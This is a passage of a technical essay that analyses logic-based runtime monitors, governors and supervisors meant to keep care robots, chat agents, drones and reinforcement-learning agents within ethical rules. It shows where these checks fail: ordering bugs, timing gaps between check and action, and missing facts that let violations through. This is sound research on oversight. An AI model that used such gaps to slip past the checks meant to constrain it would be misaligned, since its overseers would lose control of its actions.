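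Costantini later added a countermeasure to stop a potentially breaking event from defeating the requirement. In her example, rescue must never arrive late after an accident, but a traffic jam blocks the ambulance. Treating the jam as a breaking event would only excuse the delay. The added countermeasure, written after a triple bar, instead sends a helicopter or a boat, whichever can get there faster. This seems the right model for most duties to help someone, since an agent that meets an obstacle should try another way before giving up.

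### Protecting a shared resource

The example that Costantini ties most directly to ethics concerns the waste of a limited resource, such as water. She requires the available quantity `V` of a resource `r` never to fall below a threshold `th`, and blocks further consumption if it does:

```
supply_P+(r, _s) : N(quantity(r, V), V < th)
  ::: consume_A+(r, Q)
  ÷ block(consume_A(r, Q))
```

The plus sign stands for one or more occurrences, and `_s` for a quantity whose value doesn't matter. Checking starts once someone has supplied the resource, and the agent expects to consume it in portions `Q`. There are no breaking events. Now let the care robot draw water from a tank that it shares with the ward's staff, with a reserve of 100 litres:

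| State | Event | Litres left | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff fill the tank | 300 | satisfied |
| 2 | The robot takes 120 litres | 180 | satisfied |
| 3 | The robot takes 60 litres | 120 | satisfied |
| 4 | The robot takes 50 litres | 70 | violated; the robot blocks its own consumption |
| 5 | The robot tries to take 30 litres | 70 | still violated; the block stops the attempt |
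| 6 | Staff add 200 litres | 270 | satisfied |

The block prevents the next withdrawal but not the one that caused the violation, and by state 4 the robot has already used 30 litres of the reserve. The rule also does not specify when the block ends, so the designer has to program its removal after state 6. It restrains only the robot, so the staff can keep emptying the tank.

Costantini's softer version reacts earlier. It replaces the threshold with `th + f`, where `f` is a safety margin, and the reaction with `allow(consume_A(r, Q), Q < q)`, which permits only portions smaller than `q`. With a margin of 50 litres and a cap of 20, the robot detects in state 3 that the level has fallen below 150. It can then no longer take 50 litres at once, but it can still take 15. Two such portions lower the level to 105 litres and then to 90, so the cap slows the decline but does not protect the reserve.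 A single withdrawal of 70 litres could also bypass the margin entirely by taking the level from 160 to 90.

To protect the reserve strictly, the robot would have to check each withdrawal beforehand and refuse any that would leave less than 100 litres, which the meta-rules for single actions can do. The constraint over time would then cover losses that those meta-rules cannot, such as a leak or consumption by other people. Costantini suggests setting the threshold higher as a precaution, though her concern is that the level may dip between two checks.

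Costantini considers static methods hardly applicable here, because supplies and withdrawals can arrive in any order and amount. This claim is too strong if the robot is the tank's only user and refuses every withdrawal that would take the level below the reserve threshold. One can then prove in advance that its withdrawals never do so, whatever their order, because each one it allows leaves the level at or above the threshold. The argument holds when other people also draw water, since a proof about the robot's program doesn't cover what they take.

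### Checking the agent's own goals

A constraint can also refer to the agent's goals, if the program represents them in statements such as `goal(G)`, `achieved(G)` or `timed_out(G)`. Costantini calls such checks introspective. They distinguish her approach from SCIFF, a logic-programming framework that compares an agent's observable behaviour with expectations about events.

One introspective rule keeps an agent committed to its goals. It applies `NEVER` to the condition that the agent hasn't achieved a goal, still has time for it, and can still achieve it according to the information in a separate module. If the agent finds such a goal, the reaction `retry_A(G)` resumes a suspended plan or makes a new one. The designer can add the precondition that the agent has enough resources, or have the agent first reconsider whether the goal is possible. As written, the condition also covers goals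 the agent is already pursuing, so `retry_A(G)` should do nothing when a plan is running.

The rule with the most direct bearing on ethics is meant to remove goals that an agent has formed by itself and that its designer or user would not accept. The 2024 text gives it as

```
ALWAYS
  goal(G),
  not designer_specified(G) OR not user_approved(G)
  ÷ drop(G)
```

This rule does the opposite of what Costantini intends. Under her definition of a reactive rule, the agent reacts when the monitoring condition fails. The condition here describes an unacceptable goal, so it fails for an acceptable one. The agent would drop the goals that its designer specified and its user approved, and keep the others. Replacing `ALWAYS` with `NEVER` fixes this:

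```
NEVER
  goal(G),
  (not designer_specified(G) OR not user_approved(G))
  ÷ drop(G)
```

Three goals of the care robot show the difference:

| Goal | Specified by designer | Approved by user | With `ALWAYS` | With `NEVER` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver medicines | yes | yes | drops it | keeps it |
| Calm visitors by telling them more | no | no | keeps it | drops it |
| Dim the lights at night | no | yes | keeps it | drops it |

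The same mistake occurs in a rule that should make the robot recharge if its last recharge was more than six hours ago. Written with `ALWAYS`, the rule makes the robot recharge while its last recharge is recent and stops once a recharge is overdue. The mistake may go back to the forerunner of A-ILTL, where Costantini and colleagues define the action to run when the condition *holds*, so it is correct there for the condition to describe the bad state. The commitment rule uses `NEVER` and works as intended.

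Even the corrected rule needs attention before it can run in DALI, which accepts only conditions joined by "and". A designer can write two `NEVER` rules, one for each half of the "or", or state the good condition directly:

`ALWAYS designer_specified(G), user_approved(G) :: goal(G) ÷ drop(G)`

All these versions drop a goal unless the designer specified it *and* the user approved it. The robot therefore gives up dimming the lights at night even though the user likes the idea. Costantini wants agents to report new objectives to their users, but under these rules the user's approval could never keep a new objective. If the user's approval is meant to be enough, the two negative conditions should be joined by "and". Also, because `not` succeeds when the agent cannot prove approval, the robot may drop a goal while the user is still considering it. It would be safer to suspend the goal and ask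 the user.

The earlier paper by Costantini and colleagues has two introspective rules about how an agent has pursued a goal. One disables a goal that the agent has executed more often than a set limit. The other responds to an unwanted consequence by adding a constraint that forbids the agent to pursue the goal again until a certain time has passed. This countermeasure changes the rules by which the agent will check itself later. For instance, if reading aloud has woken a patient, the robot might stop reading aloud for the next two hours.

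How well these rules work depends on the underlying program. In DALI, programmers themselves define predicates such as `goal` and `achieved` and write the code that adopts or drops a goal. If a learning component changes the robot's behaviour without adding an entry under `goal`, the rule has nothing to check. Dropping a goal also doesn't undo what the robot has already done to achieve it.

### The agent's own clock and record

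Costantini describes the explicit treatment of time as an unsolved issue. Evolutionary expressions represent time only through the order of states, which depends on when the agent perceives events. She leaves a more general account of real time and deadlines to future work. The checking period, for example, is counted in states in the formal semantics, so a period of 10 means every tenth state, but the DALI rules give it in minutes or seconds. If nothing affects the robot during the night, no new states arise, so a check every ten minutes would still take place but a check every tenth state would not.

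Other monitoring languages build measured time into the logic. *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems* (Cranefield, 2005) uses a metric interval temporal logic, which can express distances in time, with an operator that binds the current time. Costantini considered metric logics in 2012 and decided against them. Most had been developed for continuous-time systems, and small differences in their definitions can change whether a question is decidable and how hard it is to compute. This keeps the logic simple, but the designer has to handle deadlines through time stamps in each rule's context.

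The constraints also depend on the agent's own record, in which the order of events can be wrong as well as their content. Costantini notes that many factors can affect the order in which an agent perceives events. In the trace of the hospital visit, the visitor came in at 14:06 and the robot cleared the screen at 14:07. If the door sensor's message had not reached the robot until 14:08, its history would show the screen already clear when the visitor arrived. The constraint would hold on that history, although the visitor had been able to read the list for a minute. Costantini proposes that a reliable third party time-stamp events when they happen. This would give the correct order afterwards, but it would not have made the robot clear the screen any sooner.

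## Turning ethical principles into rules a machine can check

The sample `solve` rule lets the care robot act only if `ethical(Context, Role, Action')` succeeds, but Costantini leaves the definition of `ethical` to the designer. If that definition lets any relative see a patient's medication list, the monitor will allow it. Constraints over time have the same gap, since someone has to choose the condition that follows `NEVER`. Hospitals tend to state their ethics in sentences such as "respect the patient's dignity", which no interpreter can evaluate.

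Designers can fill the gap by writing rules together with the people the robot will affect, or by having a program learn rules from cases that people have judged. They also have to choose a logic for expressing these rules, because ordinary logic handles some duties badly.

### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe a method for writing SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. Their main example is a robot that helps people dress at home. They start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (not doing harm), benevolence, self-improvement and justice. They do not rank these duties, and they add other principles, such as autonomy, the right to privacy and those in professional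 codes of conduct.

One principle can lead to different kinds of rules. Townsend and colleagues derive from dignity that a robot should address users by their preferred title, keep sensitive information confidential unless the user permits disclosure, and let users make their own tea if they prefer to.

Another of their rules concerns a user who asks the robot to open the curtains. A team that follows the method might arrive at it like this:

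1. The team identifies the principles that matter in the setting, here autonomy and privacy.
2. It matches the principles to the robot's capabilities. The robot can open curtains, and doing so on request serves autonomy, so the preliminary rule is to open them when the user asks.
3. Users, carers, lawyers and other people with a stake in the robot look for problems. Someone points out that the user may be undressed.
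4. The team works out which principles conflict and tries to settle the matter. It decides that privacy comes first while the user is undressed.
5. The team adds an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.

The new version goes back to stage 3, where a carer might object that closed curtains are wrong for somebody in acute distress. The team then adds a second exception, so that the robot opens the curtains if the user is undressed but highly distressed. The process repeats until nobody raises another concern. The finished rule has a default response and two hedge clauses, which are "unless" exceptions that replace one response with another.

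Townsend and colleagues call the condition that triggers an exception a defeater. Some defeaters supply a reason against the action, such as the user being undressed when the robot is told to open the curtains. Others cancel the original reason. If the words "open the curtains" came from the television, the robot no longer has any reason to open them. Both kinds become "unless" clauses, but a team that looks only for competing principles could easily miss the second kind.

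The robot must also be able to sense each condition, so the team often needs a measurable proxy for what it cares about. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that requires a firefighting drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees Celsius, in which case the rule requires nothing. The temperature is a proxy for a nearby fire, so on a hot afternoon with no fire, the rule would not send the drone away from a bystander.

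### The order of the exceptions

A computer needs a more exact reading of "unless" than a conversation does. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, take "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" to mean "if the user is not undressed, open the curtains". A listener would probably infer that the curtains otherwise stay closed. But that is only a suggestion, which the speaker can cancel without contradiction, as in "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, though she may still join remotely". The words "in which case" supply what is missing, and a rule with two exceptions becomes

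```
if C0 and not C1          then O0
if C0 and C1 and not C2   then O1
if C0 and C1 and C2       then O2
```

`C0` is the trigger, `C1` and `C2` are the conditions for the two exceptions, and `O0` to `O2` are the responses. In the curtain example, the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed, keeps them closed and explains why if the user is undressed and calm, and opens them if the user is undressed and highly distressed.

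*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to earlier formalisations that treat "unless" as an inclusive "or", because a chain of exceptions then has two non-equivalent readings. One requires at least one of "the robot opens the curtains", "the user is undressed" and "the user is distressed" to be true. The other requires both "opens or undressed" and "opens or distressed". If the user is undressed and calm, the first reading allows the robot to keep the curtains closed, while the second makes it open them. The ordered pattern above avoids this ambiguity, but it lets the second exception apply only if the first one does. This is harmless in the curtain example, because the robot opens the curtains by default for a dressed user in distress, which is also what the second exception requires.

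It is not harmless in a rule for a robot that assists diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine SLEEC rules for this robot and built software, SLEEC@run.time, to enforce them. Rule S5 applies at mealtimes:

- If the patient is not yet ready to eat, the robot gives a reminder.
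- If the patient is asleep, the robot instead tries to wake them gently, and alerts a nurse if this has not worked within five minutes.
- If the patient is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the robot lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
- If the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), the robot alerts a nurse.

Written out in the order that the software uses, the rule is

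```
if not_ready and not asleep                         then remind
else if not_ready and asleep and not rem            then wake_gently
else if not_ready and asleep and rem and not at_risk

then let_sleep, inform_nurse
else if not_ready and asleep and rem and at_risk    then alert_nurse
```

Suppose a patient is awake, not ready to eat and at risk of hypoglycaemia. The first line applies because the patient is awake, so the robot gives a reminder and never reaches the line about low blood sugar. The reminder might help, since eating raises blood sugar, but no nurse learns of the risk. None of the other eight rules covers this case. Rule S4 provides a snack and informs a nurse when a patient's glucose is low, but only if the patient asks for food outside mealtimes.

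A reader of the rule would expect something else, and De Sanctis and colleagues themselves describe the last exception as "taking priority over the others". Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could bracket the clauses differently. Under the alternative, a later exception overrides everything before it whether or not the earlier exceptions apply:

| Patient not ready to eat | Order in the software | Later exception always overrides |
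|---|---|---|
| Awake, no risk | remind | remind |
| Awake, at risk | remind | alert nurse |
| Asleep, not REM, no risk | wake gently | wake gently |
| Asleep, not REM, at risk | wake gently | alert nurse |
| REM sleep, no risk | let sleep, inform nurse | let sleep, inform nurse |
| REM sleep, at risk | alert nurse | alert nurse |

The alternative fixes S5 but breaks rule S2, which covers exercise. By default, a patient who is not exercising sees the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them, and if it has already done so, it asks on its screen how they want to continue. Suppose the encouragement works and the patient completes the set. The next exercise should follow, and it does under the software's order, but the alternative treats the earlier encouragement as an exception in its own right, so the robot asks whether the patient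 would like to stop.

Under another exception in S2, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse if the exercise causes physical problems. The software applies this exception only after the robot has encouraged the patient, so a patient who stops early because of pain hears encouragement first. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem, and they assign severe problems to the robot's ordinary program. No such reason is apparent for the order in S5.

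Reordering S5 would not help, because if low blood sugar came first, a sleeping patient without that risk would get a spoken reminder. The simplest repair is a separate rule that alerts a nurse whenever a patient who is not ready to eat is at risk. More generally, a designer can check whether each exception makes sense only when the previous one applies. Any exception that fails this test belongs in its own rule.

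Automated checks might not find the fault. De Sanctis and colleagues can detect rules that never apply and rules that give contradictory instructions, but every line of S5 applies in some situation. Their tests might not reveal the fault either, because they compared the software's output with results expected under the same reading of "unless".

The choice of facts matters as well as their order. Troquard and colleagues use "the user is dressed" as the sensed fact in their Answer Set program. In the notation of the meta-rules, the prohibition on opening the curtains could be

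`solve_not(execute_action'(open'(curtains'))) :- not dressed(user), not distressed(user).`

If the camera fails, the robot cannot prove that the user is dressed, so `not dressed(user)` succeeds and the curtains stay closed. If the designer had chosen `undressed(user)` as the fact, the robot could have opened the curtains when the camera failed.

Troquard and colleagues also show that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The robot on the ward has an easier task when it knows whether each condition is true and each response simply lists actions, because it then only has to go through the rules once.

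### Who reviewed the rules

De Sanctis and colleagues validated their nine rules in interviews with four academics, recruited by convenience sampling (choosing suitable people who are easy to reach). All four worked in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. The interviewers asked whether each rule was correct and effective, whether its principles and labels were right, and whether any rules were missing. They revised the set of rules between interviews.

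The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, but one proposed a new rule for a patient who complains of being tired during exercise. Another suggested two more rules for starting a session in a warm room, where opening the door for fresh air conflicts with the patient's wish for privacy.

The experts disagreed mainly about rule S3, under which the robot shares a patient's data with anyone who asks, unless the patient has not consented or the person is not authorised. De Sanctis and colleagues had linked this exception to autonomy because it depends on the patient's choice. One expert argued that the exception reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it protected autonomy. De Sanctis and colleagues sided with the first expert, and the final version lists privacy and the explanation owed to the person who asked, but not autonomy.

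The robot behaves the same way under either label, but the label would matter when the team revises the rule, for instance to let a doctor see the data of an unconscious patient who never consented. If consent serves autonomy, the team can weigh it against the patient's health. If it is a legal requirement, the team has to find out what exceptions the law allows.

These interviews are weak evidence that the rules suit a rehabilitation centre. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers and health practitioners to take part, and a nurse would have been more likely than a software engineer to ask what happens to an awake patient with low blood sugar. The published rule for starting a session also seems to contain an error, in a clause that two of the experts had helped to revise. In a warm room the robot should ask whether the door may stay open, but the final exception tells it to do nothing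 if "permission was not asked". In the order the software applies these clauses, the robot would ask only if it had already asked. The word "not" is probably a mistake, but it shows that people can approve a rule in English without working through its cases.

### Rules learned from labelled cases

Rules are harder to write by hand when the setting is less predictable than a mealtime. In *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021) consider online customer service, where a company's code of conduct might require honesty and confidentiality. They argue that experts can hardly write detailed rules for every situation such a code covers. Their system learns the missing rules by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples.

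In their example, a customer asks about a product's features, and the chat agent replies that the product is environmentally friendly. Dyoub and colleagues regard this as an irrelevant slogan that manipulates the customer. A small translation program turns the reply into a logical fact, and a solver applies the learned rule

`unethical(V1) :- sensitiveSlogan(V1), not relevant(V1), answer(V1).`

Under this rule, an answer is unethical if it contains a sensitive slogan and the system cannot prove that the slogan is relevant. The system's knowledge base lists "environmentally friendly" as a sensitive slogan and contains nothing about its relevance, so the solver classifies the answer as unethical. If someone adds to the knowledge base that the slogan is relevant, the solver no longer draws that conclusion.

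When no rule settles a case, the system asks a human expert to label it as ethical or unethical and to supply the information that the learning program needs. The program then adds a rule, and the solver evaluates the case again. A small invented set of labels illustrates how such a rule might arise:

| Answer | Slogan? | Relevant to the question? | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Environmentally friendly", to a question about battery life | yes | no | unethical |
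| "Environmentally friendly", to a question about recycling | yes | yes | ethical |
| "Good morning" | no | no | ethical |

A rule that classed all slogans as unethical would mislabel the second case, and one that classed all irrelevant answers as unethical would mislabel the third, the greeting. Only a rule that requires both conditions fits all three labels. Without the greeting, the program could have learned the shorter rule that every irrelevant answer is unethical, and the system would then have flagged every polite opening.

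The learned rule is easy to read, but something else must make the hardest judgement, which is whether the slogan is relevant. People also chose the predicates, and the rule has no condition for truth, so a false claim about recycling would pass as long as it was relevant. A learning program can build rules only from the features its designers have given it.

Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on only "a very small set of examples" and report no accuracy figures. They attribute the lack of data to the newness of the field and to privacy, and they set up a website to collect unethical scenarios. Inductive logic programming is a reasonable choice here because it can work with little data. However, their evidence shows that the parts of the system work together, not that its judgements are reliable. Their translation program handles only simple sentences, so the system might miss a rephrased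 slogan. In the example, the customer receives the answer before the system evaluates it. A care robot would have to run the check earlier, which Dyoub and colleagues suggest a later version could do.

### Duties that arise when another duty is broken

Troquard and colleagues use one variable for the duty to open the curtains and another for the duty not to open them. In classical logic, these variables are unrelated, so if one rule required the robot to open the curtains and another forbade it, both duties would follow without contradiction. Designers can rule out such pairs by hand. De Sanctis and colleagues, for instance, add the condition that the robot must never have to open and close the door at the same time.

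Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, defines what is forbidden and what is permitted in terms of what is obligatory. `O a` means that `a` is obligatory. An action is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it (`O ¬a`), and permitted if it is not forbidden (`¬O ¬a`). In the standard version, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. An agent can break a duty without making the logic inconsistent, because `O ¬a` and `a` can both be true.

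Some duties arise only when a robot has broken another duty. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a robot must not disclose a patient's record to a visitor, but if it does, it must tell the patient. A rule that only prohibits disclosure cannot express the second duty. Once the visitor has read the record, the robot has broken the rule whatever it does next, so under that rule, telling the patient is no better than staying silent.

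Standard deontic logic has its own difficulty with such duties, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1963. Let `d` stand for disclosing the record and `r` for reporting a disclosure to the patient:

1. `O ¬d`: the robot must not disclose the record.
2. `O (¬d → ¬r)`: it ought to be the case that, if the robot discloses nothing, it reports no disclosure, since a false report would alarm the patient.
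3. `d → O r`: if the robot discloses the record, it must report this.
4. `d`: the robot has disclosed the record.

The first two statements imply `O ¬r` (the robot must not report), and the last two imply `O r` (it must report). All four statements seem sensible, but together they contradict the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

One common solution is to rank the possible situations. The best has no disclosure and no report, the next best has a disclosure followed by a report, and one in which the robot conceals a disclosure is worse. The conditional duty `O(r | d)` holds if `r` is true in the best situations where `d` is true. Since the best situation with a disclosure includes a report, a robot that has disclosed something must report it, and this doesn't conflict with its original duty to disclose nothing.

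Time stamps can also separate these two duties, because the duty not to disclose comes before the duty to report. Time stamps do not help when two duties apply at the same time. For example, the robot should not display a record in a shared room, but if it does, the text should be too small to read from the next bed.

Costantini's reactive rules produce much of the same behaviour without deontic operators. A designer can write the prohibition with `NEVER` and specify telling the patient as the reaction. However, the rule does not represent the reaction as a duty that the robot might also fail to fulfil. If the patient is asleep and the robot never delivers the message, the designer needs another constraint to detect this. The SLEEC language of De Sanctis and colleagues has a similar limit. Its "within five minutes, otherwise alert a nurse" specifies what to do when the first duty fails, but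 the grammar does not allow the fallback to have its own deadline or fallback.

Troquard and colleagues argue that classical logic is enough for rules from the SLEEC method, and that specialised logics are valuable for more complex norms. Classical logic does seem to be enough for the curtains example. On a ward, though, privacy breaches will sometimes happen and staff have to deal with them, so it is hard to avoid contrary-to-duty rules, which set out what to do once a duty has been breached.

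### When principles conflict

A richer logic can show that two duties conflict, but someone still has to decide which should give way. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, separate the two tasks. A moral rule specifies what is acceptable in a context, and an ethical rule ranks the values behind the moral rules. Their example is a self-driving car with two moral rules:

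- Prudence: on ice, drive at no more than 30 km/h.
- Respect for other drivers: on a motorway, drive at no less than 80 km/h.

On an icy motorway the car cannot follow both. If the ethical rule puts prudence first, the designer can replace the pair with two compatible conditions:

`ice → speed ≤ 30`

`motorway and not ice → speed ≥ 80`

Bonnet and colleagues want to prove such properties before the agent runs, but a runtime monitor could check the same conditions. They also suggest that an ethical rule might reverse the ranking of the two rules when the car is on its way to an emergency department. The car would then have to drive at 80 km/h or more on ice, which is unlikely to help the passenger. A careful driver might choose 50 km/h, but both rules forbid that speed, and the car must follow whichever one ranks higher. Bonnet and colleagues take the ranking as given and don't cover how to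 construct it.

The care-robot rules don't rank ethical principles in a fixed order. De Sanctis and colleagues note which principles each clause serves and which it sacrifices, and which principle takes priority changes from clause to clause. In S5, waking a sleeping patient for a meal puts beneficence above dignity, but letting a patient in REM sleep continue to sleep reverses this, so no fixed ranking of the two could produce both clauses. Deciding clause by clause is more flexible, but it gives the robot no guidance in conflicts that nobody discussed.

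Townsend and colleagues accept that a team may be unable to agree on how to resolve some conflicts. They recommend identifying these conflicts and setting a policy for how to proceed. They argue that handing such a conflict to a machine would not settle it, because people would start to dispute the machine's legitimacy instead.

### Whether ethics can be written as rules

Some philosophers doubt that any set of rules could capture what is right. Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, hold that a fact may count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. If a visitor is the patient's husband, that is usually a reason to tell him how she is. If he has been violent towards her, the same fact may be a reason to tell him nothing. The designer can add an exception for violence, but particularists expect that exception to have its own exceptions, and the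 list never to be complete. Critics of machine ethics add that people recognise such cases through experience and sympathy, which a rule-following robot lacks.

Townsend and colleagues concede much of this. They write that applying a principle "always involves judgement", that writing rules takes imagination and common sense, and that a set of privacy rules need not capture everything that respect for privacy requires. They claim only that rules can express some key features of a principle in a particular context. This is a good reply for a robot with a few capabilities in one building, but a much weaker one for a general-purpose assistant, whose designers cannot list the contexts it will meet.

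Defenders can also point out that people can revise the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues' software lets staff replace the rules while the robot is running, and the loop in Townsend and colleagues' method continues as long as someone raises concerns. But revision helps only after somebody notices a bad outcome, so it works better for visible, minor mistakes, such as a robot encouraging a patient who wanted silence, than for a disclosure that nobody detects.

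The third reply is to leave difficult cases to people. Four of the nine care-robot rules can end with the robot alerting or informing a nurse, and a designer could also have the robot ask a nurse before any sensitive action that no rule covers. De Sanctis and colleagues instead count the robot's state as ethically acceptable by default whenever no rule is triggered. They assume that the rules are complete, which is the first assumption particularists would dispute.

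Having the robot ask a nurse about cases its rules don't cover doesn't help when a rule applies but gives the wrong answer. Suppose the violent husband has pressured his wife into consenting. The robot finds her consent on record and tells him what he wants to know. Its rules don't mark the case as difficult, although a nurse who had seen the couple together might have hesitated. The hospital could require a nurse to confirm every disclosure to a relative, but it would then need enough nurses to handle the requests.

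## Separate governors and supervisors

Costantini's meta-rules run in the agent's own interpreter. Other researchers check the agent's actions in a separate module, called a governor or supervisor, that can veto or change the agent's choice before it acts. The agent can then be a planner, a learned program or anything else that produces actions, and it doesn't have to be rebuilt in a logic-based language. The module can prevent more or less depending on what information it receives and when it can intervene.

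### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed his ethical governor for military robots that can use lethal force. He took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines from running too fast. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype in 2009.

The governor receives a proposed attack, along with what the robot has perceived about the target and its surroundings. It holds constraints that come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Some constraints forbid force, for example near a religious site. Others oblige the robot to use it, for example against a type of target named in its orders. The check has three steps:

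1. If the attack breaks any forbidding constraint, the governor blocks it.
2. If no obliging constraint calls for the attack, the governor also blocks it.
3. Otherwise the governor looks for a weapon and a way of using it that would be effective without excessive harm to civilians and their property. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

In the notation of the meta-rules, the first two steps amount to

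`permit(Attack) :- obliged(Attack), not forbidden(Attack).`

The governor therefore blocks an attack that no constraint covers, whereas Costantini's procedure runs any action that no meta-rule covers. In one simulated mission, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. They would be legitimate targets elsewhere, but a constraint protects cemeteries, so the governor withholds fire.

If the cemetery is missing from the drone's map, `not forbidden(Attack)` succeeds and the governor may permit the attack. The same happens if the robot mistakes farmers for fighters. Noel Sharkey and other critics of autonomous weapons have focused on this weakness because they doubt that robots can reliably tell civilians from combatants. Doing nothing is also a less suitable default outside warfare. For example, a care robot that does nothing may leave a patient with dangerously low blood sugar.

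### Winfield's consequence engine

In 2014, Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu took a different approach with a consequence engine, which predicts an action's results instead of comparing the action with a list of constraints. They tested it on small wheeled robots in an arena where part of the floor represented a hole. One robot ran the engine, and simpler robots represented people who might walk into it.

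The engine receives the positions of the robots and the hole, and a list of movements available to its own robot. It simulates each movement a few seconds ahead and estimates how safe each would be for the robot and for the "people". If the people would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot can choose any movement that is safe for itself. Otherwise the engine allows only the movements with the least harmful outcome for the people, even if the robot has to abandon its own goal.

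When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot reliably blocked its path and diverted it. When two headed for the hole at once, the robot saved neither in 14 of 33 runs (42 per cent), one in most of the others, and both in a few. The engine compared the options afresh in every cycle and kept no record of its last choice. If the two were in similar danger, a small change in their positions could reverse the ranking, and the robot switched between them until it was too late to save either. It would probably have saved more if it had stayed with its first choice, as a BDI agent does with an intention.

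Simulation can detect harms that the rules omit. A rule against `share` does not cover `display`, but an engine that predicted what the visitor would learn would treat the two alike. However, simulating a fall into a hole is much easier than predicting what a visitor will infer from a remark, so the method seems better suited to physical harm than to privacy.

### A supervisor for learned behaviour

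Many agents learn what to do, so they have no rules for a programmer to inspect. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, which selects an action in each situation. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues connect a rule-based supervisor to an already trained policy.

They tested it on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts. Eating a ghost harms nobody, but the rule is a useful test because it conflicts with something the agent has learned to do and violations are easy to count.

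Suppose Pac-Man is in cell (2,3), a scared ghost is in (2,5), and Pac-Man can go north, go east or stop. The supervisor works as follows:

1. It receives the positions, the ghost's state and the three possible moves.
2. It translates them into logical facts and adds "counts as" rules for this situation. The ghost is one step from (2,4), the cell to the north, so moving north counts as eating the ghost. Pac-Man can't know where the ghost will go, and the supervisor treats any move that could reasonably end in eating it as a violation.
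3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives that moving north is forbidden. Its logic allows rules to have exceptions and priorities.
4. The supervisor passes the two remaining moves to the policy, which picks the one with the higher expected reward.

Sometimes every move is forbidden. The supervisor then takes each move in turn, assumes that it is obligatory, and computes

`score = rules applied − rules defeated`

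A rule is defeated if it conflicts with the move. The supervisor forwards the move with the highest score, or all the moves that tie for it. Neufeld and colleagues trace the idea to Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who preferred to break as few commands as possible. The score gives every rule the same weight, so a care robot using it might disclose a diagnosis, which breaks one rule, rather than wake a patient and block a doorway, which breaks two. The result also depends on how the designer divides the rules, since a prohibition written as two rules counts twice.

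In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) ran each version of the game 1,000 times. Their "hungry" policy had learned to eat scared ghosts, while their "safe" policy had learned to avoid all ghosts.

| Rules | Policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
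| No supervisor | safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Eat no ghosts | hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no ghosts | safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts or power pellets | hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts; avoid whole areas around power pellets | hungry | 0% | −175 | 0 |

With the vegan rule, the hungry policy ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of about 1,740, and won almost as often. Its score fell because it rarely collected points for ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues had earlier reported that their agent ate no ghosts under this rule, but they tested it in only 100 games and had trained it less thoroughly. The longer test gives a better idea of how often rare violations happen.

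Neufeld and colleagues proved that the vegan rule leaves Pac-Man without a permitted move only when ghosts block both of his two ways out, or when he is in a dead end and a ghost blocks the only exit. The supervisor can then pick the least bad move, but it cannot warn him before he gets trapped.

Another failure came from timing. In a preliminary test with the rule against eating blue ghosts, Pac-Man and a blue ghost entered the cell with the power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the supervisor permitted it. The game then made the ghost scared, and Pac-Man ate it. Costantini's meta-rules have the same gap between check and action.

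The low scores near the bottom of the table come from separating the supervisor from the policy. Pac-Man can win without eating power pellets, but the rule against eating them created four more places where ghosts could trap him. The policy had also learned to move as if no cell were off limits, so it kept recommending the direction the supervisor had blocked. Its second choice was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could then stand still until a ghost caught him. Similarly, a care robot that has learned the shortest route through a ward might wait outside a door it is no longer allowed to use, even when another route is open.

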